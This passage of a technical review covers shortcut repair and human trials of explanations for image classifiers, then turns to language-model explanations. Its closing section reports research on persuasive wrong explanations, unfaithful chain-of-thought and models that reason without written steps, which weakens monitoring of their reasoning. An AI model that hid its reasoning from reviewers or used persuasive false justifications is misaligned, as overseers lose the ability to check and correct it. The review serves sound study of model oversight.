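| With 448 images marked unchanged | 0.0128 | 0.99 |
| With 1,331 images marked unchanged | 0.0133 | 1.03 |
| Chest X-rays, 199 images | 0.00057 | 1.0 |
| With 46 images marked unchanged | 0.00095 | 1.7 |
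| With 46 annotated images chosen at random | 0.00049 | 0.9 |

On CIFAR-10, 1,331 images raised robustness by about 3% and barely changed clean accuracy. The gain is small but probably real, since the area usually varied by only about 0.0001 between similar training runs. The labels were less dependable. Two annotators judged the same 106 images and agreed on 72 of them (68%).

The X-ray result is larger but much less certain. One annotator judged 150 attacked films and marked 46 as unchanged, which enlarged the training set by 23%. The random selection is a useful control because it added 46 films from the same 150, of which on average only about 14 would be ones the annotator had marked unchanged. Robustness fell to 0.9 times its original value with the random selection, which suggests that the human judgements mattered and that extra films alone did not help.

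But the test set had only 48 X-rays, so a few of them could account for much of the difference. Woods and colleagues warn that the 1.7-fold increase may be inflated. A hospital should treat the result as a reason to run a larger trial, not as an estimate of the benefit. The repair also targets sensitivity to small changes, so it would not teach the network about nipple shadows unless the attacks happened to produce them.

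### Penalising reliance on a marked region

A reviewer who knows where the shortcut is can mark it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed training a network to give correct answers while keeping its gradient small wherever a person has marked the input as irrelevant:

loss = classification error + λ × sum of (gradient at each marked input)² + a small penalty on the weights

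The gradient here is of the network's log confidences, summed over all classes. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square identified the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on the training images had a test accuracy of 55%, compared with 96% for the same design on ordinary digits. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

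Reviewers do not have to mark the whole dataset. In a toy task with two equally valid rules, marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network switch rules, as long as every training batch included marked images. Choosing λ takes more care because engineers usually pick such settings by accuracy on validation data, and if those data contain the same shortcut, the network that uses it most may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the classification error.

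If nobody knows what to mark, a program can mark the inputs with the largest gradients, train a second network that avoids them, and repeat. An expert then compares the resulting networks. On the digits with grey squares, one extra round restored ordinary accuracy.

In explanatory interactive learning, an expert makes such corrections throughout training. The expert sees a prediction with its explanation and can correct either one before training continues. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski et al., 2020) applied this method to plant research. Networks that classified leaves as healthy or diseased were using the nutrient solution in the background, and the explanations could show a biologist that a correct answer had the wrong basis.

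### When the repair changes only the explanation

A gradient penalty can make a shortcut disappear from the heatmap without removing it from the model. Let m be the brightness of a hospital marker, with m = 0 when it is absent and m = 1 when it is present. Suppose the marker contributes

3m² − 2m³

to the nodule score. The gradient of this expression is 6m − 6m², which is zero at both m = 0 and m = 1. If every training film has one of these two values, the penalty is zero and a gradient heatmap shows no reliance on the marker. Yet erasing the marker lowers the score by 1, the marker's full effect.

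In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found this problem in a network trained to classify points on a plane, where only the horizontal position should have mattered. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was vertical near every training point, as it should be, but curved in between, so moving a point up or down could still change its predicted class. They also proved, for a family of smooth statistical models, that zero gradients at the training points do not prevent such changes unless the whole model is strongly smoothed.

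Strong smoothing removes the loophole but can also weaken the response to the core feature. On a harder version of the digit test, where the decoy filled half the image, the penalty reduced the typical gradient on the decoy half to 0.0023. That small value is misleading on its own because the penalty also suppressed the gradient on the digit half. The decoy gradient was still about 26% as large as the digit gradient.

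Penalties that do not use a person's marks can also remove the wrong features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied models that combine named concepts with other features from a pretrained network. Some of those other features are real causes of the outcome and some are shortcuts. If a cause and a shortcut always occur together, an L1 penalty, which favours using few features, may keep the shortcut and drop the cause.

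Hong and colleagues conclude that an L2 penalty, which shrinks squared weights, reduces reliance on shortcuts, though it can also suppress causes. A small calculation suggests that even this is too optimistic. Suppose the outcome equals the cause exactly, and the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with the cause. Without a penalty, linear regression gives the cause a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength 0.5 changes these weights to 0.48 and 0.31. The penalty shrinks the weights overall, but it makes the model rely on a shortcut it had ignored.

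### Training on changes to the marked region

Heo and colleagues treat a person's marks as directions in which the model has to be robust. Training then checks what happens when the marked region changes:

loss = L(x) + α × [largest L(x + δ) over permitted changes δ to the marked region]

L is the classification error, α sets the weight of the second term, and no marked input may change by more than κ. This is adversarial training confined to the mask, so the model can still use the nodule. In the marker example, changing the marker input by 0.1 from either end of its range moves the score by only 0.028, so training with κ = 0.1 would leave the shortcut in place. Training has to allow a change of 1, the difference between a film with the marker and one without it.

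The method is weaker when the marked region is large. Heo and colleagues analysed a case with D irrelevant inputs that all reveal the answer and one relevant input that is slightly noisy. Training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D), where K measures its precision. For K = 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant input and 0.09 with a hundred, because random changes to many inputs largely cancel. Searching for the worst-case change helps but may miss the most harmful combination of changes, so the researchers also combined the search with the gradient penalty.

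The table shows accuracy on the worst group in each dataset. For the skin images, the groups depend on the diagnosis and on whether the image contains a coloured patch. Half of the non-cancerous images contain one.

| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes to the marked region | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
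| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The skin-lesion column does not show that the repaired networks missed more cancers. The ordinary network recognised 79.6% of cancers, compared with 63.2% with the gradient penalty and 70.4% with both methods. The ordinary network had probably treated the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer, which caused false alarms but also helped it catch real cancers. Although the repair improved results for the worst group, a dermatologist might reasonably refuse to use the repaired network.

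Singla and colleagues applied a similar idea to all of ImageNet in 2022. Their method, Core Risk Minimization, adds random noise to everything outside the core region and trains the network to give the right class anyway:

changed image = x + z × (1 − c)

Here z is the noise and c is a mask that is 1 on the core region. The masks come from the neural features that crowd workers labelled as core. If an image has no mask, c is 1 everywhere and training proceeds as usual. The researchers left a random half of the training batches free of noise, because otherwise the networks adapted too closely to the noise and lost accuracy on clean images. They also tried penalizing gradients outside the core region.

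| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise outside the core | Accuracy with noise on the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% |
| Noise | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% |

The combination raised accuracy under background noise by almost 12 points without reducing clean accuracy. The last column is evidence that the network didn't just become more tolerant of noise in general. If it had, it should also have done better with noise on the core, but it did slightly worse. The test used the same type of noise as the training, though, so it doesn't show how the network would perform on a natural photograph with an unusual background.

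General adversarial training cannot replace these masks. Singla and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets relied more on spurious features than ordinary ResNets did. This is plausible, because a lake that fills half a photograph is a robust clue that an attacker limited to tiny changes cannot remove.

### Retraining the last layer

Often a network has learned the core feature and simply gives the shortcut too much weight. An engineer can then keep the network's features and refit only the last layer. Wang and colleagues used their spuriosity rankings to choose the images. The spuriosity of an image is

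average over the class's spurious features of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

An otter photograph with a high score shows more water than is usual in otter photographs. The researchers took the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 ImageNet classes with a known spurious feature and adjusted the last layers of five different networks on them.

The adjustment reduced the accuracy gap between images with strong and weak spurious features by 10 to 20 percentage points, to below 5, but lowered overall validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Using 100 random images per class or images the network had misclassified did not close the gap, so the benefit came from the choice of images. The final gap partly reflects the stopping rule, because the researchers stopped training as soon as the gap fell below 5 points.

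Earlier work had found that refitting a model's last layer on held-out data helped even when those data seemed as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the group proportions were the same in both sets, and large improvements when the held-out data represented the groups more evenly.

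Some methods achieve this balance without anyone labelling the groups. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each image a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the network's confidence in the correct class. With γ = 4, an image with a confidence of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with 0.9. The network tends to have low confidence on images without the shortcut, so they gain influence. Mislabelled images also gain influence, which is a reason for a person to review the images with the highest weights.

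*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies this kind of repair in linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a network's existing features. Whitening transforms those features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. But adjusting the last layer can't help if the network has no feature that separates a nodule from a nipple shadow. The engineer then has to retrain more of the network, usually with additional films.

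### A toxicity classifier whose bias reversed

In 2021, Wong and colleagues examined a repair that seemed to have worked. Toxic-BERT, a text classifier that detects abusive comments, had learned to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of abuse. Other researchers had trained a corrected version, Debiased-BERT, to reduce this bias.

Wong and colleagues gave Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT a sparse last layer, so that each decision depended on only a few features, and displayed the words that activated each feature. In Toxic-BERT, 27% of the words displayed for features that indicated toxicity referred to nationalities, religions or sexual identities. In Debiased-BERT, none did, so a reviewer who checked only for the original fault would have approved the repair.

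The same words made up 43% of those displayed for features that indicated a comment was not toxic. The classifier now treated identity words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless, rather than ignoring them.

To confirm this, the researchers took sentences that the sparse version had correctly classified as toxic and added one identity word to the end. Adding "christianity" changed the answer to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. The standard Debiased-BERT classified 62.2% of the same altered sentences as non-toxic, so the sparse layer did not cause the fault, but the fault was much harder to see in the standard version's own last layer. Someone could have hidden abuse from the corrected classifier by adding one word.

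The flip rate alone does not show how strongly the word affected the classifier. In the three examples Wong and colleagues print, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52 and fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold. A reviewer repeating the test should also record the change in score and try adding a neutral word, since any extra word might push a borderline sentence across the threshold.

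### A procedure for checking a repair

The toxicity case suggests testing for the opposite fault as well as the original one, and the skin-lesion results show that a repair can harm a group nobody was watching. For the nodule classifier with a hospital marker, a reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. **Set aside groups before the repair.** Collect films with and without nodules, and with and without the marker, which makes four groups. Keep them out of training, and do not use them to choose λ or decide when to stop. Compare the old and new models on every group. With 50 films in a group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

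2. **Edit the suspected feature in both directions.** Add the marker to films without it and remove it from films that have it. The nodule score should hardly move either way. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a similar design with a patch planted on training images of dogs. As more of the dogs had the patch, the network did worse on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. Testing only one of these would miss half of the fault.

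3. **Include control edits.** Place a neutral shape of the same size on the film, to see whether any edit disturbs the model. Then remove the nodule itself, which should lower the score. A model that ignores the marker because it has become insensitive to everything would fail this check.

4. **Change the test method.** If training added noise to the marked region, test with natural films or a different kind of edit. For the plant leaves, Heo and colleagues replaced the background with a constant colour.

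5. **Repeat the stability test.** Retraining changes the network, so earlier results about its explanations no longer apply. Explain the same films again before and after tiny changes, and search for attacks on the prediction too. A heatmap that has moved away from the marker counts as support only if the edits in step 2 agree with it.

6. **Look for a replacement shortcut.** Group the new model's errors again and inspect them. In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, networks that had to avoid one set of clues took up others, and after several rounds some returned to the grey squares.

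7. **Compare with a repair that lacks the reviewer's knowledge.** Train another model with the same number of extra films, chosen at random. If it improves just as much, the reviewer's marks or labels were not the cause.

The hospital should decide in advance which losses in performance it would accept. A small fall in overall accuracy may be acceptable if the classifier then works at other hospitals. If the repaired model misses more nodules on films without the marker, as the repaired skin classifiers missed more cancers, the engineer should first check whether a lower threshold for reporting a nodule would catch them without too many false alarms. If it would not, the old model, with a warning about the marker, may be safer until more films are available.

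## Measuring whether explanations help people find faults

A hospital can find out whether a reviewer's marks improved a nodule classifier by comparing the repaired model with one repaired without them. It can test an explanation the same way, by comparing reviewers who had it with reviewers who did not.

### Designing the trial

The experimenters need a model with a fault they know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults by altering the training data. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to judge bone age from the X-rays. To check that the network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the tag and computed

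spurious score = images now assigned to the tagged class / all images tested

They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut.

A trial needs to test reviewers on a normal model as well as a faulty one. If 80% of reviewers reject the faulty model after seeing an explanation, but 70% also reject the normal one, the explanation has mostly made them suspicious. Only the 10-point difference is evidence that they can tell the models apart.

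Experimenters should decide at random who sees the explanation and who sees only the predictions. A third group should get a control explanation, which looks like a real one but does not depend on the model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a map of the parts of an image that naturally catch the eye as their control. If such a map helps as much as a real heatmap, the heatmap's benefit probably comes from people studying the images more carefully. Each participant saw only one condition, because people tend to do better the second time they work through the same images.

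The trial should score how many faults people find, not how satisfied they are. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate how well they understood an explanation method, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average rating fell from 3.8 after the task to 3.5 after participants saw their own results. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. Trust is no better a measure, because selectively chosen rules led most of the law students in one group to trust a biased bail model.

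### Trials with planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the five models:

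| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The heatmaps did little to help participants decide which models to reject. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They also relied on the predictions to reject a model whose last layer had random weights and one that was classifying breeds it had never been trained on.

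The model that relied on the background was a better test of the heatmaps. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not mark the part of the image they expected, yet their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. The study compared three kinds of heatmap but had no group without heatmaps, so it does not show how much the heatmaps helped. It suggests that experimenters should choose faults that leave the displayed predictions correct, because otherwise participants may detect the fault just by seeing that a prediction is wrong.

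The 2022 trial had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned that the model might rely on spurious signals and others were not. One group saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw one of three explanations: SmoothGrad heatmaps, a list of influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance. The median ratings used the same five-point scale:

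| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only with a warning. TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if somebody has thought of the tag as a possible concept, so this result doesn't help much with faults nobody suspects.

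The result is slightly better for explanations than the paper's title suggests. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, one point lower than the normal model, while people who saw only predictions rated both models 4. But a 3 means they were undecided, and a hospital could easily put a model into use when its reviewer is undecided. Seeing the training images made people less enthusiastic about both models and did not help them tell the two apart.

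Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) compared gradient heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. In the dog-breed task, the average score was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have concluded that the model used it. The spurious score would have distinguished the two models.

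*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective. The two positions are compatible because an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut without a person noticing it.

### Predicting the model's output

Another kind of trial tests simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. A reviewer who understands that a classifier relies on snow should be able to predict its incorrect answer for a husky in the snow.

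Colin and colleagues turned this into a utility score. Participants study K images with the model's predictions, either with or without explanations, and then predict its output for new images:

Utility-K = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Participants saw no explanations during the test, because a heatmap could give away the answer without teaching them anything about the model. They trained in three sessions of five images each, and predicted the model's output for seven new images after each session. The overall utility score combines the three sessions as an area under a curve.

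Prior knowledge can distort such a test. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who ignores the explanations and names the animal will predict 90% of its outputs. For the two tasks with familiar animals, the researchers therefore chose images so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers this strategy's score to 50%.

The study recruited 1,150 people to compare six kinds of heatmap in three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network separated two plant families by details of their leaves that most people don't know. The third used a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. About 240 people per task passed the attention checks, or roughly 30 per condition.

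| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 for huskies and wolves corresponds to an average accuracy of about 82%, compared with 62% without explanations. SmoothGrad and Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect, also helped significantly. These results are the best evidence in these trials that heatmaps can help people understand a biased model. However, the bias was large and easy to see, since a person only had to notice that the heatmap marked snow or grass instead of the animal.

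None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the model responds to their length, shape or colour. Their finding that heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation. Lengthening the ears in an image could in principle show whether their length matters, but the trial did not include altered images.

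Faithfulness did not predict usefulness either. Some of the heatmaps with the best scores on a deletion test were among the least useful to people, so a hospital can't use such a test in place of a trial with people.

### Accepting or rejecting a single prediction

The 19 studies in *HIVE*, each with 50 participants, are closer to a radiologist's daily work because participants had to decide whether individual predictions were correct. Most of the studies used photographs of birds that few people could identify, and the researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to use the explanations.

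In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. Besides Grad-CAM, the bird studies tested BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and two prototype-based networks:

| Explanation | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
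| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made people more trusting. People could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones with Grad-CAM or ProtoTree.

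In the main task, participants saw a photograph with four possible classes, each with its own explanation, and chose the class they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The heatmaps gave almost no help on the photographs where a reviewer would need to overrule the model.

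The participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. Robust training lowers accuracy by a similar amount, about eight points on average for networks of the same design. People may therefore say they would accept that loss to get an explanation, even one that doesn't help them catch errors.

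*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that *HIVE*'s tests of the prototype networks separated the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, which the networks themselves do not do. Kim and colleagues also simplified ProtoTree, asking participants to make only its last two decisions, because the full tree had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. These changes may partly explain the networks' low scores, but Grad-CAM's results do not depend on them.

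In an earlier experiment, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) tested whether people accept a network's answers about attacked images. The attacks altered ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and reduced a ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five crowd workers saw each altered photograph with the network's new answer and said whether the answer was relevant to the image. At least four of the five said yes for 22.01% of the successfully attacked photographs. That share rose to 30.80% when other workers saw only the eight patches that LIME ranked highest.

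Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and an attack often changes the network's answer to another object that is really there, so the 22.01% does not mean that the attack fooled people. At least four of five workers accepted the same network's answer for about 58% of the ordinary photographs it had misclassified.

Stock and Cisse interpret the increase to 30.80% as a benefit, because the explanation made the network's mistakes more understandable. In one of their photographs, the patches revealed a real tripod that people had overlooked, which would help a reviewer. But in others, hiding the rest of the image would mislead a reviewer by making a wrong answer such as "torch" or "honeycomb" look plausible. The experiment does not separate these effects. A control group that saw eight random patches would have shown how much of the increase came from hiding most of the picture.

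### Do robust models help people more?

The case for using robust models in human review rests largely on how readable their explanations look, but few researchers have measured that readability with people. In 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that there was still no in-depth study of robust models and human perception. Singla and colleagues tested Barlow only with features from a robust network, so their studies can't show whether an ordinary network's features would have worked equally well.

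*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image networks, including an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. The study tested 767 units from these networks and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

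When the example images were synthetic, made by following the gradient to raise or lower the unit's activation, people did significantly better with the robust ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one. They also did better with it than with any other network except GoogLeNet, a design from 2014. Real photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images for every network. With photographs, people scored about 80%, and most differences between networks were too small to be significant.

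Robust training therefore improved the less useful kind of example. This fits the Barlow study, in which crowd workers more often preferred heatmaps on real photographs to feature attacks. Feature attacks alter real photographs, so they might still work better than images made entirely by a program. The 80% figure came from the easiest version of the task, which used the photographs that activated the unit most and least. It fell sharply when the differences in activation were smaller.

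This evidence concerns whether people understand single units, not whether they find faults. A person may recognise that a unit responds to water without realising that a shark classifier depends on it. McCoppin and colleagues still listed whether more robust explanations improve human performance as an open question in 2023. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science students marked spurious concepts in interpretable models, but does not compare robust networks with ordinary ones.

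There is little evidence that robust models help people find faults. A hospital could test the idea by planting a marker shortcut in an ordinary and a robust nodule classifier and asking separate groups of reviewers to look for it. If 40% of reviewers found it with the ordinary model and the hospital wanted to detect a rise to 60% with the robust one, it would need about 95 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is far more radiologists than most hospitals could spare, which may be one reason these trials mostly use crowd workers.

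It may also be possible to make an ordinary network easier to interpret without robust training. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) takes one image, makes slightly altered copies of it and removes the network's connections that matter little for them. It then computes the explanation from this reduced network, while the original still makes the decisions. Keeping only the connections relevant to the image is meant to make it easier to interpret units that respond to several unrelated things.

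In a human study, 24 volunteers completed 746 tasks on photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. Each task showed a photograph with two marked regions, one for the correct class and one for the class the network had chosen. It also showed a synthetic image of features that activate one of the two classes, without naming the class. The volunteers had to pick the region that matched the synthetic image, or say that they couldn't decide.

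| Answer | Ordinary synthetic image | With SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Intended region | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Other region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Undecided | 22.9% | 12.6% |

More than half of the 13-point gain came from people deciding more often. Among those who decided, the share who picked the intended region rose only from 73.6% to 79.9%. The intended region also came from another heatmap method, Score-CAM, not from a planted fault. The volunteers may therefore have agreed more often with Score-CAM without getting better at explaining the network's mistake.

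### When an altered image changes what people see

Reviewers who read an altered image as an explanation rely on their own perception, which the alteration can also affect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs by attacking ordinary and robust versions of a ResNet-50. Crowd workers saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

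The largest changes had an L2 norm of 30 across 150,528 input values, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.077 per value if colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. Random changes of that size do not affect what people see, and changes from the ordinary network had hardly any effect. With changes from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, did not have this effect.

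These results help explain why attacks on robust networks look meaningful. People and robust networks respond to many of the same changes, although people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did. More robustness was not always better, since a network trained against larger attacks was less efficient at disrupting people's answers.

But a recognisable animal in the altered image is not evidence that the original contained anything like it. The method worked 55% of the time on arbitrary photographs from the internet and 70% of the time on random noise, although the noise images often looked unconvincing for some categories. Woods and colleagues used nearly the same amount of change, an RMSE of 0.075, to make their sandwich explanations, so the horse in one of them should not be taken as evidence about the sandwich.

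A radiologist could make the same mistake with a chest X-ray. If an attack raises the nodule score and a nodule appears, the radiologist learns which features the network associates with nodules, but shouldn't conclude that the original film contained a faint one. As with other explanations, radiologists should record their own reading before seeing the altered film, then compare the two films side by side. They could also ask for a version altered towards a finding the patient certainly does not have. If that version looks just as convincing, the apparent nodule is weak evidence about the patient.

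It is unclear how strongly the effect would influence a careful expert. Gaziv and colleagues found similar results for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, but a radiologist can study a film for minutes and has the original for comparison.

Researchers have also used related methods to teach people image categories. This suggests that altered images could help to train radiologists, but people who study many of them may also learn the network's mistakes. Someone who learned about great white sharks from the altered images of Woods and colleagues might come to expect water in pictures of the sharks. A trial of such explanations should therefore end by testing reviewers on unaltered images whose correct labels are known, to see whether they have started to make the same errors as the network.

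## Reviewing explanations that language models write

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, whereas a radiologist who wants to know why an image network reported a nodule needs a separate program to compute a heatmap or alter the film. People find the model's reasons easy to follow, but it can write a plausible reason for almost any conclusion, even when that reason had nothing to do with how it reached the conclusion.

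How much a reviewer can learn from a model's explanation depends on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer. A reason stated after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. Reasoning written beforehand, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. However, the model can also do part of the work internally and never write it down.

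A reviewer can also look inside the model. When the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which a second program can break down into labelled features. The model doesn't write the labels, so it can't phrase them persuasively, but they may still misdescribe what it computed.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

*When AI Persuades*, a 2026 study by Shutong Fan, Lan Zhang and Xiaoyong Yuan, measured how much people trust a wrong answer that comes with a plausible reason. The researchers took questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, and had the model Llama 3.3 write a few sentences supporting a right or wrong answer. They discarded the least convincing explanations.

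The study had 205 participants, recruited from a US university and a crowd-work site. Each saw 40 questions in random order with the AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main basis for the rating:

| Basis of the rating | Share of ratings (wrong / right answers) | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
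|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When participants relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong and right answers almost equally. The difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant. With roughly 4,000 of these ratings for wrong answers and 1,300 for right ones, a difference large enough to matter would probably have shown up. Participants based most of the remaining ratings on general trust in AI, which they cited more often for wrong answers (14.4%) than for right ones (10.6%).

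Trust in wrong answers was nearly the same in both rows, so the second row doesn't show that knowledge protected people from them. Prior knowledge was associated with higher trust in right answers. The average of 4.47 may combine low ratings from people who knew that the answer was wrong with high ratings from people who had made the same mistake themselves. Vadillo and colleagues describe this second effect as human error confirmation. Participants also named the basis after seeing the answer, so anyone who recognised a right answer was likely to credit their own knowledge.

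Trust in wrong answers averaged 4.79 on medium questions and 4.73 on hard ones, about a point higher than on easy ones, so people trusted wrong answers more when they were less able to check them. The researchers also found more misplaced trust in factual fields such as medicine than in mathematics or law.

The study measured how much people said they trusted an answer, not what they decided to do. A radiologist could rate their trust in an answer 5 out of 7 and still order another scan. It had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations raised trust. The figures also don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers made three quarters of the answers wrong and picked convincing explanations for them.

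Fan and colleagues treat such explanations as an attack, which could be carried out through the input, the model or the delivery channel. But a language model can also produce an equally fluent justification for an ordinary mistake. A reviewer who has only the stated reason should therefore check the answer against another source, such as the film, the patient's record or a textbook.

### When the written steps matter

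Written reasoning is better evidence than a stated reason because engineers can test whether it affected the answer. They can delete or alter a step, let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step was probably unnecessary.

In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a similar practice in an investigation of harmful behaviour by several companies' models. Its researchers wanted to know what a model had understood when it acted, because a model that overlooks a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices the harm and goes ahead. They read the model's reasoning but treated it cautiously, citing work from 2023 and 2025 on how such reasoning can be unfaithful. They also looked at how the behaviour changed in nearby runs and in runs with part of the set-up removed.

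Some problems may be too hard for a model to solve without written steps, in which case the steps must contain at least some of the real work. This is one reason to expect written reasoning to be faithful, but it is getting weaker as models solve harder problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The most that any earlier model had managed was problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

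A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out any steps doesn't need the steps it writes for a 10-minute one. It may still follow those steps, but a reviewer can no longer infer that it does from the difficulty of the problem. Future designs could make the written steps even less complete. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra can do some reasoning outside the written sequence.

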